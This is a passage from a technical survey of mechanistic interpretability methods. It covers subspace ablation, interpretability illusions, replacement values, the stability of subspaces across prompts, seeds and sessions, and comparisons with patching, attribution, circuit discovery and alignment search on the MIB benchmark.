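A model that writes long answers can also recover by reading what it has just written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. Instead of removing a subspace, they pushed the model's hidden state at every token of its answer along a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while pushing it towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, stopped to say it had made a mistake, and returned to probability.

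The model restarted like this in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Without the push, the models tested produced no restarts in 7,892 responses.

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that didn't. They found 26, and when they set them all to zero, the rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. As a control, they ablated three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly. The rate rose to 4.2%, which is within the margin of error. On 20 new questions, ablating the selected features reduced successful restarts by 30 to 45%.

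So the selected features do contribute to the restarts. But nearly three quarters of the successful restarts on the original questions still occurred after ablation, which could mean that most restarts don't need these features or that other features compensated for them. The selected features also don't all detect off-topic text. About half were no more active on it, and ablating either the positively or the negatively associated features reduced restarts by a similar amount.

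The trajectory here could easily mislead by suggesting that the model detects the disturbance in its hidden state. The 26 features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic text as in responses without a restart, and their activity declined after the correction. But when McKenzie and colleagues gave an undisturbed model the off-topic text as the start of its own answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the disturbed model on the same questions. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% of the disturbed model's. Reading the text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even without a disturbance to detect.

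The model's recovery after the restart is harder to explain, because the push continues. Under the push, the model's relevance score was 8.7 when it wrote with no earlier text, and 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage of the same length as the corrected text. The text it had naturally written after a restart scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. Selection could explain some of the rest, since they chose these 447 responses because the model had recovered, but compared them with newly sampled continuations.

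This is a reason for ablation studies to run the model on text it generates as well as on fixed text, because fixed text prevents any recovery that depends on the model's own words.

### A direction that only looks necessary

The second error can happen in a state with just two numbers. Suppose the first number is 1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. The output depends only on the second number, which is 0 on every normal input.

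Ablating the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from the singular state h = (1, 0) subtracts (0.5, 0.5), because the component of h along v is 1/√2. This leaves (0.5, −0.5) and changes the output from 0 to −0.5. For a plural noun, the state becomes (−0.5, 0.5) and the output changes to 0.5. The ablation has made the output depend on grammatical number, which the intact network ignored.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem for activation patching. Copying the component along v from the singular state into the plural state gives (0, 1), and the output changes as if the network normally used grammatical number. The direction v combines two directions. The first carries the information but is *disconnected* from the output, while the second can change the output but is *dormant*, meaning that its value doesn't differ between the inputs.

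Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 neurons that write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on anything later. A search that rewards any change in the output can combine one of these dimensions with a dormant direction. In the name task, distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, but it was in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. The same search found a faithful direction elsewhere, and Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

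Their test splits the direction into a part the next weights can read and a part they can't, then repeats the intervention with only the readable part. In the example, the readable part is (0, 1). Removing it from (1, 0) changes nothing, so the effect of removing v depended on the unreadable part.

Two more checks expose the illusion in this example. The first is to remove both dimensions, which leaves (0, 0) and returns the output to 0. A network is unlikely to need a subspace if removing even more does no harm. The second is to fit a new probe to the altered states, which can still read singular or plural from them. Jiang contrasts the illusion with ordinary probe ablation, where the information survives, so the intervention never tests whether the network needs it. In this example the information also survives, but the output changes for some other reason.

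### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They see the results as discoveries about how networks distribute information over many neurons.

They first argue that the test can reject a good direction. In their example, a network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x. The third number carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction gives an output of 5, but patching along only the readable part gives 1.8.

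That figure depends on leaving the readable part at its original length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length one closes the gap, because the patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues' original test does this rescaling, but they wrongly say that it would make the gap larger. The example therefore doesn't count against the test in that form.

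Their broader point is more convincing. Real hidden states vary in many directions that the next weights can't read, so a direction that tracks this variation will often have an unreadable part, and that alone is no reason to reject it. v is misleading because its readable part never varies on normal inputs.

Wu and colleagues also question Makelov and colleagues' experiments. In the feed-forward layers, patching the direction produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues used a more sensitive measure, which counts partial changes in the scores of the two names. A partial change can show that a dormant direction has some influence, but it is weak evidence that someone could mistake the direction for the model's main mechanism.

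The remaining disagreement is partly about description. Let w = (1, −1)/√2. The second number in the toy state equals the component along v minus the component along w, divided by √2. On normal inputs the two components are equal and cancel, so the network can be described either as ignoring grammatical number or as reading it along both v and w with opposite signs. Both descriptions predict the same output after every intervention, so ablation cannot distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the second description, but find it implausible that so many feed-forward layers would contain such cancelling pairs. Ahmad and colleagues still described the claim as contested in 2026.

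The first description seems more useful for determining what the intact network relies on. Removing both dimensions leaves the output unchanged, so the network doesn't need grammatical number to produce it.

### States outside the normal range

In the toy example, every normal state has 0 as its second number, but the ablated states don't. Ablation has moved them outside the set of states that inputs can produce, which Wu and colleagues call the data-induced submanifold. Rushing and Nanda warn that this is a general problem with ablation, because training never shaped how a network responds to such states.

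In Pythia-160M, for example, setting the output of a head in the last attention layer to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been raising that score. No later component could have caused the increase, so it must have come from rescaling the final state.

A trajectory can help detect unusual states if it is shown with the off-map distance. In the toy network, a principal component map fitted to intact states would keep only the first number, so it would not show the change that affects the output. The off-map distance would show it by rising from 0 to 0.5. In a real network, it is useful to compare the distance from each ablated state to its nearest intact state with the same distance for intact states from held-out runs.

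Removing a subspace the network needs can also produce an unusual state, so such a state doesn't prove that the damage is misleading. A later return to normal doesn't prove recovery either, as with the states that Fernando and Guitchounts moved around a grid.

### Choosing a replacement value

Ahmad and colleagues use the dose to compare replacement values. Suppose a component is 3 for a true statement and 2 for its false version. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −5, far beyond the −1 of a full swap. It gives the false statement a dose of +5, which exaggerates the signal already there. A model could then fail on true statements and do very well on false ones, although the experimenter meant only to remove information.

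The average, 2.5, gives both statements a dose of 0. But for a pair with values of 3.0 and 2.9, the same average gives the first statement a dose of −9. So the average is neutral for typical pairs but can be extreme for pairs whose values differ very little.

With resampling, the strength of the intervention depends on which input supplies the replacement value. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts and found that the removal worked well on average, but results varied substantially between prompts.

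Optimal ablation replaces a subspace's activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss on the data used to choose the optimal one. Resampling can't either, if the replacements are independent of the input, because the average loss over many replacement values can't be lower than the loss at the best one. If performance still falls under optimal ablation, a badly chosen constant isn't the cause. However, the constant has to be tested on held-out data, and it may lie outside the normal range of activations. It may also be the value for which later layers compensate best, which would make a needed subspace look even less important.

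None of these replacements fixes the toy illusion. If you set the component along v to any constant c, the second number becomes c/√2 − 0.5 for singular nouns and c/√2 + 0.5 for plural ones, so it can't be 0 for both. Resampling also fails, because the output changes whenever a singular noun's component is replaced with a plural noun's, or the reverse. The experimenter has to choose a different direction.

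## Stability across prompts, training seeds and sessions

When the experimenter repeats the work with other prompts, other trained copies of the network or other sessions, four results can stay the same or change, and they don't always change together:

- *The estimated subspace*: whether the search returns the same directions.
- *The size of the ablation effect*: whether performance falls by the same amount.
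- *The shape of the trajectory*: whether the ablated path leaves the intact one at the same point and in the same way.
- *The conclusion*: whether the results still support a claim such as "the network needs this subspace for this task".

Suppose ablating a subspace lowers accuracy by 40 points with one prompt wording and 25 with another, while ablating random subspaces lowers it by 2. The effect size differs a lot between wordings, but both results suggest that the network relies on the subspace. If the drops are instead 5 and 3 points, and ablating random subspaces lowers accuracy by 4, a difference of only two points changes the conclusion, because only the first drop is larger than the random one.

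### What can differ between sessions

A session is one run or conversation with its own context, sampling seed and software state. If the weights are fixed, every session starts with the same network, so any difference between sessions must come from factors like these.

- *Context.* Earlier messages, standing instructions or retrieved documents change the hidden states directly.
- *Sampling.* A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. With a different seed it writes different text, and it then reads that text.
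- *Numerical noise.* Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once. The differences are tiny, but they can decide a near tie between two tokens, after which the texts diverge.
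- *Model updates.* A company that hosts a model may replace its weights without changing its name. The weights are then no longer fixed, and the experimenter is studying a different network. Downloading the weights prevents this.

If the context, the seed and all the software and hardware settings are the same, a second session repeats the first and adds no evidence. A claim that a subspace is "stable across twenty sessions" therefore means little unless the experimenter specifies what differed between them.

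### Measuring whether two subspaces agree

To compare two subspaces, find the direction in one and the direction in the other that are closest together. The angle between them is the first principal angle. Then find the closest pair among the directions at right angles to the ones already chosen, and continue until no directions are left. Two subspaces with r dimensions have r principal angles, and a common agreement score is the average squared cosine:

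agreement = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θᵣ) / r

The overlap score is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) write the same score as tr(PP′)/r, where P and P′ project onto the two subspaces, r is the dimension of each subspace, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They define it over bootstrap resamples, which are new datasets made by drawing examples from the original with replacement. Comparing resamples shows how much the estimated subspace depends on the particular examples, but it can't reveal a dependence on wording if every example has the same wording.

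For example, suppose one plane in three dimensions is spanned by the first two axes and another by the first axis and (0, 0.6, 0.8). They share the first axis, so one angle between them is 0°. The other is about 53°, with a cosine of 0.6, so the score is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. Two random planes in three dimensions score almost as high, 0.67 on average. In general, two random r-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space score r/D on average, so the score should be reported with this baseline.

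Ablating two subspaces can have the same effect even if their overlap score is low. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal score 0.1. If the network uses only that shared direction, removing either subspace has the same effect. Even subspaces with a score of 0 can have equal effects. For example, if the state holds two copies of a variable and the next layer acts only when both are present, removing either copy stops the behaviour.

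Subspaces with a high agreement score can also have different effects when ablated. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share nine directions score at least 0.9, but if the network uses only the tenth direction of one of them, only ablating that subspace has an effect. The agreement score therefore can't replace comparing the effects of ablation.

### Changing the wording

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a proposed answer was correct and changed only the instruction. For example, they asked whether the answer was incorrect, or told the model to reply "No" for a correct answer and "Yes" for an incorrect one. Their main results cover fourteen combinations of four models and four datasets.

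A linear readout was first built from the final hidden state before the model's reply, using the difference between the class means under the ordinary yes-or-no question. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, was 0.815 on the ordinary question but only 0.650 on the negated one, where guessing would give 0.5.

A made-up state with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let j be the model's judgment, 1 for correct and −1 for incorrect, and let e be the reply it is about to give, 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". Under the ordinary question, j and e are equal, so the readout j + e separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Under the negated question, e is −j, so the readout is always 0. A readout that gives e more weight, such as j + 2e, would then rank the answers backwards. The real readout ranked them mostly backwards in one combination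 of model and dataset, where its AUROC fell to 0.17.

To find directions like e, Jang and colleagues took the states for the same input under two instructions and subtracted one from the other. They centred these differences and kept the directions along which the differences varied most. This method doesn't require labels for which answers are correct. The resulting subspace, which they call the *expression subspace*, usually had about eight dimensions.

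To choose the number of dimensions, they estimated the subspace on two separate halves of the data and kept the largest number for which every principal angle had a cosine of at least 0.95 (an angle of about 18° or less). This is stricter than requiring a high average score, because one mismatched direction is enough to fail the test.

Removing this subspace from the readout raised its AUROC on the negated question from 0.650 to 0.802. A readout fitted directly on that question scored 0.805. Removing the subspace from the recorded states instead gives the same ranking, but the model never runs on the altered states. The test therefore shows what an observer can read under different instructions, but it can't show which directions the model needs.

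The subspace was estimated on two wordings of the instructions and tested on three others. The table gives the median AUROC.

| Instruction | Original readout | Subspace from other wordings | Subspace from the same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.704 | 0.760 | 0.780 |
| "False" means correct | 0.676 | 0.764 | 0.795 |
| "0" means correct | 0.763 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Negated question | 0.674 | 0.763 | 0.802 |

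Subspaces estimated from other wordings gave roughly 70% or more of the improvement, both here and when estimated on the three wordings and tested on the two. On five new wordings unrelated to the original ones, the subspace also raised the average AUROC on the negated question from 0.652 to 0.792. So the effect is fairly stable across wordings, but the directions may have changed more or less than the effect did, because the test doesn't measure the angles between subspaces from different wordings.

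The original and corrected readouts also show why testing with a single wording isn't enough. About half of the original readout's squared length lay in the expression subspace, so removing that part turned its direction by about 45°. Yet the two readouts did almost equally well on the ordinary question, at 0.815 and 0.818, and the difference between them appeared only under the other instructions.

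Erasing the identity of the instruction with LEACE or INLP didn't help. On the negated question, the median AUROC was 0.694 before erasure, 0.695 after LEACE and 0.689 after INLP, compared with 0.805 after removing the expression subspace. A possible reason, based on the toy state, is that negating the question flips the sign of e for every input but leaves its average at 0 if half the answers are correct. A method that only makes the averages equal can therefore leave e in place.

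The readout's stability across prompts also depended on the layer. Halfway through the models, it scored between 0.78 and 0.79 whether the question was ordinary, negated, or required "No" for a correct answer. At 90% of the depth, it scored 0.81 on ordinary questions, 0.63 on negated ones, and 0.65 on those requiring "No". A subspace taken from the last layers may therefore depend more on the wording than one from the middle.

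In another experiment, Jang and colleagues did intervene on the running models. They added the readout direction to the state three quarters of the way through and measured how much the reply meaning "correct" gained over the other reply.

| Reply that means "correct" | Gain per unit added | Combinations with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2.39 | 14 of 14 |
| "A" | 1.30 | 14 of 14 |
| "B" | 0.46 | 13 of 14 |

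Random directions changed the gap by at most 0.0003. The size of the effect varied fivefold, but this direction favoured a verdict of "correct" almost everywhere. However, at 90% of the depth, the average effect for "B" reversed to −0.16.

### Changing the examples in the prompt

A milder change is to keep the prompt's format and replace the examples. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 to 48 pairs of a description and a word, such as "dried grape" and "raisin", followed by a new description. They repeated each condition five times with different randomly chosen pairs.

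In the middle and late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, a version of canonical correlation analysis that compares many sets of states at once found a shared subspace of about 1,180 dimensions. The subspaces from different sets of examples agreed more as the number of examples rose from 1 to 24, and further examples made little difference. The arrangement of words within the subspaces also became more similar, meaning that pairs of words close together with one set of examples tended to be close with another.

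Xu and colleagues report that these arrangements and subspaces agreed better in larger models. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, they found that random subspaces often affected the output at least as much as the conceptual subspace. They conclude that smaller models rely less on a distinct conceptual subspace. Subspace size is another possible explanation, because each random subspace had as many dimensions as the conceptual one.

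| Model | Dimensions of the subspace | Dimensions of the state | Average agreement of random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,180 | 8,192 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,221 | 5,120 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,250 | 4,096 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,292 | 3,584 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1,537 | 2,048 | 0.75 |

The last column is the r/D baseline. In Qwen2.5 3B, a random subspace covers three quarters of the state, so it should contain much of what the model uses. Any two subspaces of that size must share at least 1,026 dimensions, so their agreement is at least 0.67. A fairer comparison between models would remove the same fraction of each model's state.

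The comparison is much cleaner in the 70B model, where a random subspace covers only 14% of the state. Removing the conceptual subspace at one of the most sensitive layers lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1, reducing its probability to less than about 37% of its original value. Removing random subspaces had a much smaller effect.

As the number of examples grew, the subspace became more stable, but removing it did less damage. Xu and colleagues interpret the results as a "more robust reliance" on the subspace, partly because keeping only the subspace still preserved performance. That supports the claim that the subspace is sufficient, but the shrinking ablation effect suggests it became less necessary, as we would expect if more examples gave the model other ways to reach the answer.

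Choosing a subspace for its stability can also leave out directions that the model uses. Enlarging the subspace to 2,048 dimensions clearly reduced the agreement between sets of examples, even though larger subspaces agree more by chance. But removing the larger subspace did more damage, and patching it restored more performance. The extra directions vary with the examples but still seem to matter to the task.

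Xu and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement of words carries over when the subspace has moved. Suppose the prompt describes a raisin and the experimenter wants the model to answer "crepe".

1. With one set of examples, subtract the state for "raisin" from the state for "crepe", within the subspace.
2. Rotate this difference into the subspace for a second set of examples, using a rotation learned from other words.
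3. Add it to the state for "raisin" in the second context, and measure how far the model's preference moves from "raisin" to "crepe".

In the 70B model, this worked almost as well as using a difference from the second context, and far better than the same procedure with random subspaces. Because the rotation can correct for any turn of the subspace, the test can succeed even if the agreement score is low. The result is good evidence that the relations between words are stable, but it provides little evidence about whether one fixed subspace would work for every prompt.

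All five repetitions used the same task format and the same kind of descriptions. The results therefore cover new examples better than new wordings.

### Changing the training run

Retraining a network can change the algorithm it learns, in which case there may be no matching subspace to find. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through a series of shuffles. Jiang's S₃ task is the version with three objects.

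Researchers found two main algorithms for combining a series of shuffles. In the *associative* algorithm, the model combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Eight shuffles take three rounds. The *parity-associative* algorithm uses the fact that every shuffle is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps. The model first works out whether the total is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, then uses the associative method to choose among the rest.

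Some models learned the associative algorithm and others learned the parity-associative algorithm, even when the runs differed only in the order of the training data. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm when they started from pretrained weights and the parity-associative one when they started from random weights. First training a model to predict parity pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm.

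The evidence comes from activation patching and probes. A linear probe could decode parity from the early and middle layers of the parity-associative models, but only from the last layer, or not at all, in the associative models. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a network could match the patterns expected of an algorithm without implementing exactly that algorithm.

The study didn't ablate subspaces, but we can predict from its results what an ablation would do. In parity-associative models trained on three objects, the final states form a triangular prism. One direction encodes parity, and position in the perpendicular plane encodes which of three pairs of orders contains the answer. If an ablation removed only parity, the model should still find the right pair but have to guess between its two members, so its accuracy should fall to about 50%, compared with 17% for guessing among all six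 orders. In an associative model, a linear search of the middle layers would find no parity direction to remove.

An average over training runs could easily hide differences between networks. If an ablation lowers accuracy by 90 points in five networks and by 0 in five others, the average drop is 45 points, which is far from the result in any of them. Researchers should therefore report results for each network separately, especially when the spread is as wide as in some of Jiang's experiments.

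Testing on longer sequences is a quick way to tell associative networks from parity-associative ones before ablating anything. Both kinds did well on sequences up to about the length they had trained on, so accuracy there doesn't distinguish them. On longer sequences, the associative models generally kept working, while in the parity-associative models parity stayed accurate at lengths where the full answer had begun to fail.

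The agreement score can't compare networks that started from different random weights, because a given coordinate of one network's state has no particular connection to the same coordinate in another's. Researchers can instead compare the networks' ablation effects, or first align their states on the same inputs, as canonical correlation analysis does. They need to test other training runs only if their claim extends beyond one particular model, and they need many for a claim about transformers in general.

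### Consistency across recordings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have faced this problem for longer, because they rarely record the same neurons in two animals. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, introduced CEBRA and tested whether its maps of neural activity agree between recordings. In one test, they trained a separate map for each of several rats running along a track, then measured how much of the variation in one rat's map a linear function of another's could explain. CEBRA's maps agreed better than those of t-SNE, UMAP and an autoencoder-based method. The researchers had chosen the settings to make the maps consistent, so agreement may be slightly lower in new recordings.

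Another test compared two recording methods in mice that watched the same film. Electrodes recorded the electrical activity of neurons in some mice, and a microscope recorded calcium signals, an indirect measure of that activity, in others. The maps from the two methods were more alike when they used more neurons, and training one model on both kinds of data made them more alike still.

Part of this agreement could come from the labels. CEBRA used features of the film to decide which moments belonged together, and every mouse saw the same film, so training pushed the maps towards a similar layout. But the labels alone can't explain why maps from the primary visual cortex agreed better with one another than with maps from other brain areas, since all of them used the same film.

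For language models, the precedent is useful mainly for testing the map. If two CEBRA maps of the same hidden states disagree because they were trained from different random seeds, the shape of the path in either map isn't reliable. A drawback of the linear fit for ablation studies is that it can hide a rotation or stretch of the whole path, and also a shift if the fit includes a constant.

The analogy with sessions is weaker. Most of the sessions Schneider and colleagues compare come from different animals, so they are closer to separately trained networks than to separate conversations with one model. Even in a single animal, electrodes can shift between recordings and the brain keeps learning. A network with fixed weights has the same units in every session, and the experimenter can record all of them, so there is no need to align sessions before comparing them. The study only recorded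 activity, so it can't show whether a lesion's effect would have been stable.

### Testing it directly

No published study appears to have ablated a subspace, embedded the resulting trajectories and repeated both in separate sessions of the same model. The experiment would not be difficult with a model whose weights are public:

1. Choose several wordings and several sessions, and write down what differs between the sessions, such as the earlier conversation or the sampling seed.
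2. Estimate the subspace separately for each wording and compute the agreement scores, with r/D as the baseline.
3. Ablate one fixed subspace in every run, then repeat with the subspace estimated for that wording.
4. Compare each ablated run with its intact partner and with random-subspace runs, using one map for all wordings and sessions.

The third step separates two kinds of instability. If the fixed subspace works for every wording but the re-estimated subspaces don't, the search is unreliable, and the network may be using the same directions throughout. If the fixed subspace works only for its own wording and the re-estimated ones work everywhere, the network probably uses different directions for different wordings.

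Prompts with different wordings produce different trajectories even without ablation. A comparison between wordings should therefore use the shift that ablation causes in each prompt's trajectory, instead of the ablated trajectories themselves.

### More wordings or more sessions?

With limited computing time, the experimenter has to decide what to repeat. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the drop in accuracy after an ablation varies for three reasons. Some wordings show larger drops than others, with a variance of 0.010. Some sessions do too, with a variance of 0.001, for example because the earlier conversation affects every wording in that session. A residual variance of 0.004 covers everything else. If each of W wordings runs once in each of S sessions, the standard error of the average drop is

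√(0.010/W + 0.001/S + 0.004/(W × S))

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the one that unlimited wordings and sessions would give.

| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wordings × 4 sessions | 20 | 0.049 |
| 5 wordings × 8 sessions | 40 | 0.047 |
| 10 wordings × 4 sessions | 40 | 0.037 |
| 1 wording × 20 sessions | 20 | 0.101 |

Doubling the number of sessions barely reduces the standard error, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five wordings. Even with unlimited sessions, five wordings would leave a standard error of 0.045. Doubling the number of wordings instead would take the same number of runs and reduce the error by about a quarter.

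Treating the 20 runs in the first design as independent is a common mistake. The three variances add up to 0.015, so the standard error would come out as √(0.015/20) ≈ 0.027, little more than half the correct value. An average drop of 0.08 would then look like three standard errors when it is about 1.6.

The smaller figure would be correct if the 20 runs used 20 different wordings, each in its own session. That design gives the most precise estimate possible from 20 runs here, but it can't separate variation between wordings from variation between sessions. A small pilot that runs every wording in every session can estimate the variances first, and the main experiment can then devote its runs to whichever source is largest.

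## Comparison with other ways of locating a computation

Subspace ablation is one of several ways to find where a network carries out a computation. Each method tests something different, so two methods can correctly identify different parts of the same network. In this table, a run means passing one input through the network.

| Method | Question | Unit | Cost | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
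| Probing | Can an observer read the variable here? | Direction or subspace | One run per input, plus a small classifier | The network may not use what the probe reads |
| Activation patching | Does the content here change the answer? | Anything from a neuron to a whole layer | One run per unit tested | The result depends on which second input you choose |
| Gradient attribution | Roughly how much would patching each unit change the answer? | Neuron, head, block or connection | A few runs for all units together | It misses units whose effect has levelled off |
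| Circuit discovery | Which parts are together enough for the behaviour? | Usually heads, blocks and connections | Scoring every part, then testing circuits of several sizes | The circuit changes with the inputs and the scoring method |
| Distributed alignment search | Which directions carry a variable from a proposed algorithm? | Subspace | A training run for each layer and token | It can find directions the network doesn't normally use |
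| Sparse autoencoder features | Which learned features carry the variable? | Feature | Training a large autoencoder for each layer | The features leave out part of the state |
| Subspace ablation with trajectories | What fails without these directions, and how do later states change? | Subspace | Several runs per input, plus random controls and new probes | Self-repair hides a loss, or unusual states exaggerate it |

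These methods can disagree even about the layer, as Jiang found with probing and ablation.

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says that circuit discovery gives strong causal evidence but takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to the choice of inputs. It describes a simpler method, ranking parts of the network by the size of their activations or weights, as one that takes little compute but gives only correlational evidence.

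### Activation patching

Patching needs two inputs with different answers. One could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary", and the other could be the same sentence with the names swapped.

1. Run the network on the first input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second input and record its answer.
3. Run it on the second input again, but at one chosen place insert the activation saved from the first.
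4. Measure how far the answer moves towards "Mary".
5. Repeat this for every other place of interest.

Researchers often pair a clean input, which the network handles correctly, with a corrupted one, which lacks the relevant information. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether the network needs the clean activation. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply this information, restoring one head brings the answer back, but corrupting one does no harm. If the network needs both heads, corrupting one breaks the answer, but restoring one doesn't bring it back.

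The choice of second input also affects which parts of the network patching finds. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the second sentence contains a random new name, patching identifies the parts that promote "Mary" over a random name, which may not be the parts that promote "Mary" over "John".

### Gradient attribution

A large model has far too many connections to patch one by one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

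estimated effect = (activation on the second input − activation on the first) × slope

The slope is how quickly the answer's score changes as the activation changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every unit.

Estimating the effect of patching from the slope works badly where the score has levelled off. Suppose an activation is 3 on the first input and 0 on the second, and the answer's score equals the activation up to a maximum of 1. Patching in the second value lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

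Integrated gradients correct much of this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs. With five points, at activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true effect of −1. Relevance patching, a newer method, instead changes the rules for computing slopes, for example by treating the attention pattern as fixed.

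### Circuit discovery

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. To find one, researchers usually score every part with patching or attribution, keep the highest-scoring parts, and replace everything else with its value on another input. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is sufficient for it in that setting. Subspace ablation instead removes the candidate subspace and leaves everything else in place, to test whether the behaviour depends on that subspace.

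Scoring parts one at a time can miss heads that back each other up. Either of the two heads above can supply the name, so both score zero.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two-digit numbers by working out whether to carry a one.

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with a variable for the carry.
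2. Take two sums, 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. Only the first needs a carry. If the program works on the first sum but takes its carry from the second, it outputs 32 instead of 42.
3. Choose a layer and token in the network, and start with a few random directions at right angles.
4. Run the network on 17 + 25, but replace the part of the hidden state along those directions with the part from 30 + 47.
5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent so that, over many such pairs, the network's output matches the program's more often.
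6. Measure how often the outputs match on new pairs.

The replacement in step 4, h′ = h − Ph + Ph₂, uses the same formula as resampled ablation. An ablation study counts any wrong answer as damage, but here only 32 counts as success, and a network is unlikely to output 32 just because something has disrupted it. However, the method needs a hypothesis, and any direction that produces the predicted answer will pass, including the kind responsible for the subspace illusion.

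The search mostly failed for the carry variable. The outputs matched 54% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, which Mueller and colleagues consider chance. These models may not use a carry, or they may encode it in a way that no linear subspace captures.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to compare methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks are the name task above, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

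One track tests circuits. Its basic measure is faithfulness:

f = (circuit's gap − empty circuit's gap) / (full model's gap − empty circuit's gap)

The gap is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer to the other input, and the empty circuit is the model with every part ablated. The benchmark measures f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. It then computes two scores, the average of f, where higher is better, and the average distance between f and 1, where 0 is best. The table gives the second score.

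| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Gemma, colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Attribution patching of whole heads and blocks | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

A circuit that recovers nothing until it contains the whole model would score 0.75, because the largest partial circuit tested has half the connections. A circuit that recovers nothing up to 2% of the connections and everything from 5% onwards would score about 0.03.

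Integrated gradients did best overall. On Qwen, exact patching did much worse than attribution patching, which only approximates it. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching usually ranked the true connections below the others, with an AUROC of 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow. Both methods score each connection separately, so that can't explain the difference between them.

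The other track tests how well a method finds a variable, using the matching score from step 6. Alignment search scored highest on most variables when averaged over layers, partly because it learns directions by maximising that same score on training data. Choosing individual neurons with similar training came second, and choosing principal components or sparse autoencoder features was generally no better than choosing neurons. For example, when Llama had to name a city's continent, alignment search scored 75%, neurons 68%, autoencoder features 64% and principal components 62%.

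None of the methods in these main comparisons projects out a subspace, fits a new probe afterwards or follows a trajectory. The circuit track ablates connections, heads and blocks, and the variable track changes subspaces only by swapping their contents. So we don't know how subspaces found by ablation would rank. They would be easy to enter, because an entry is just an invertible map and a list of the dimensions that hold the variable. Saha and colleagues' learned coordinates already have this form.

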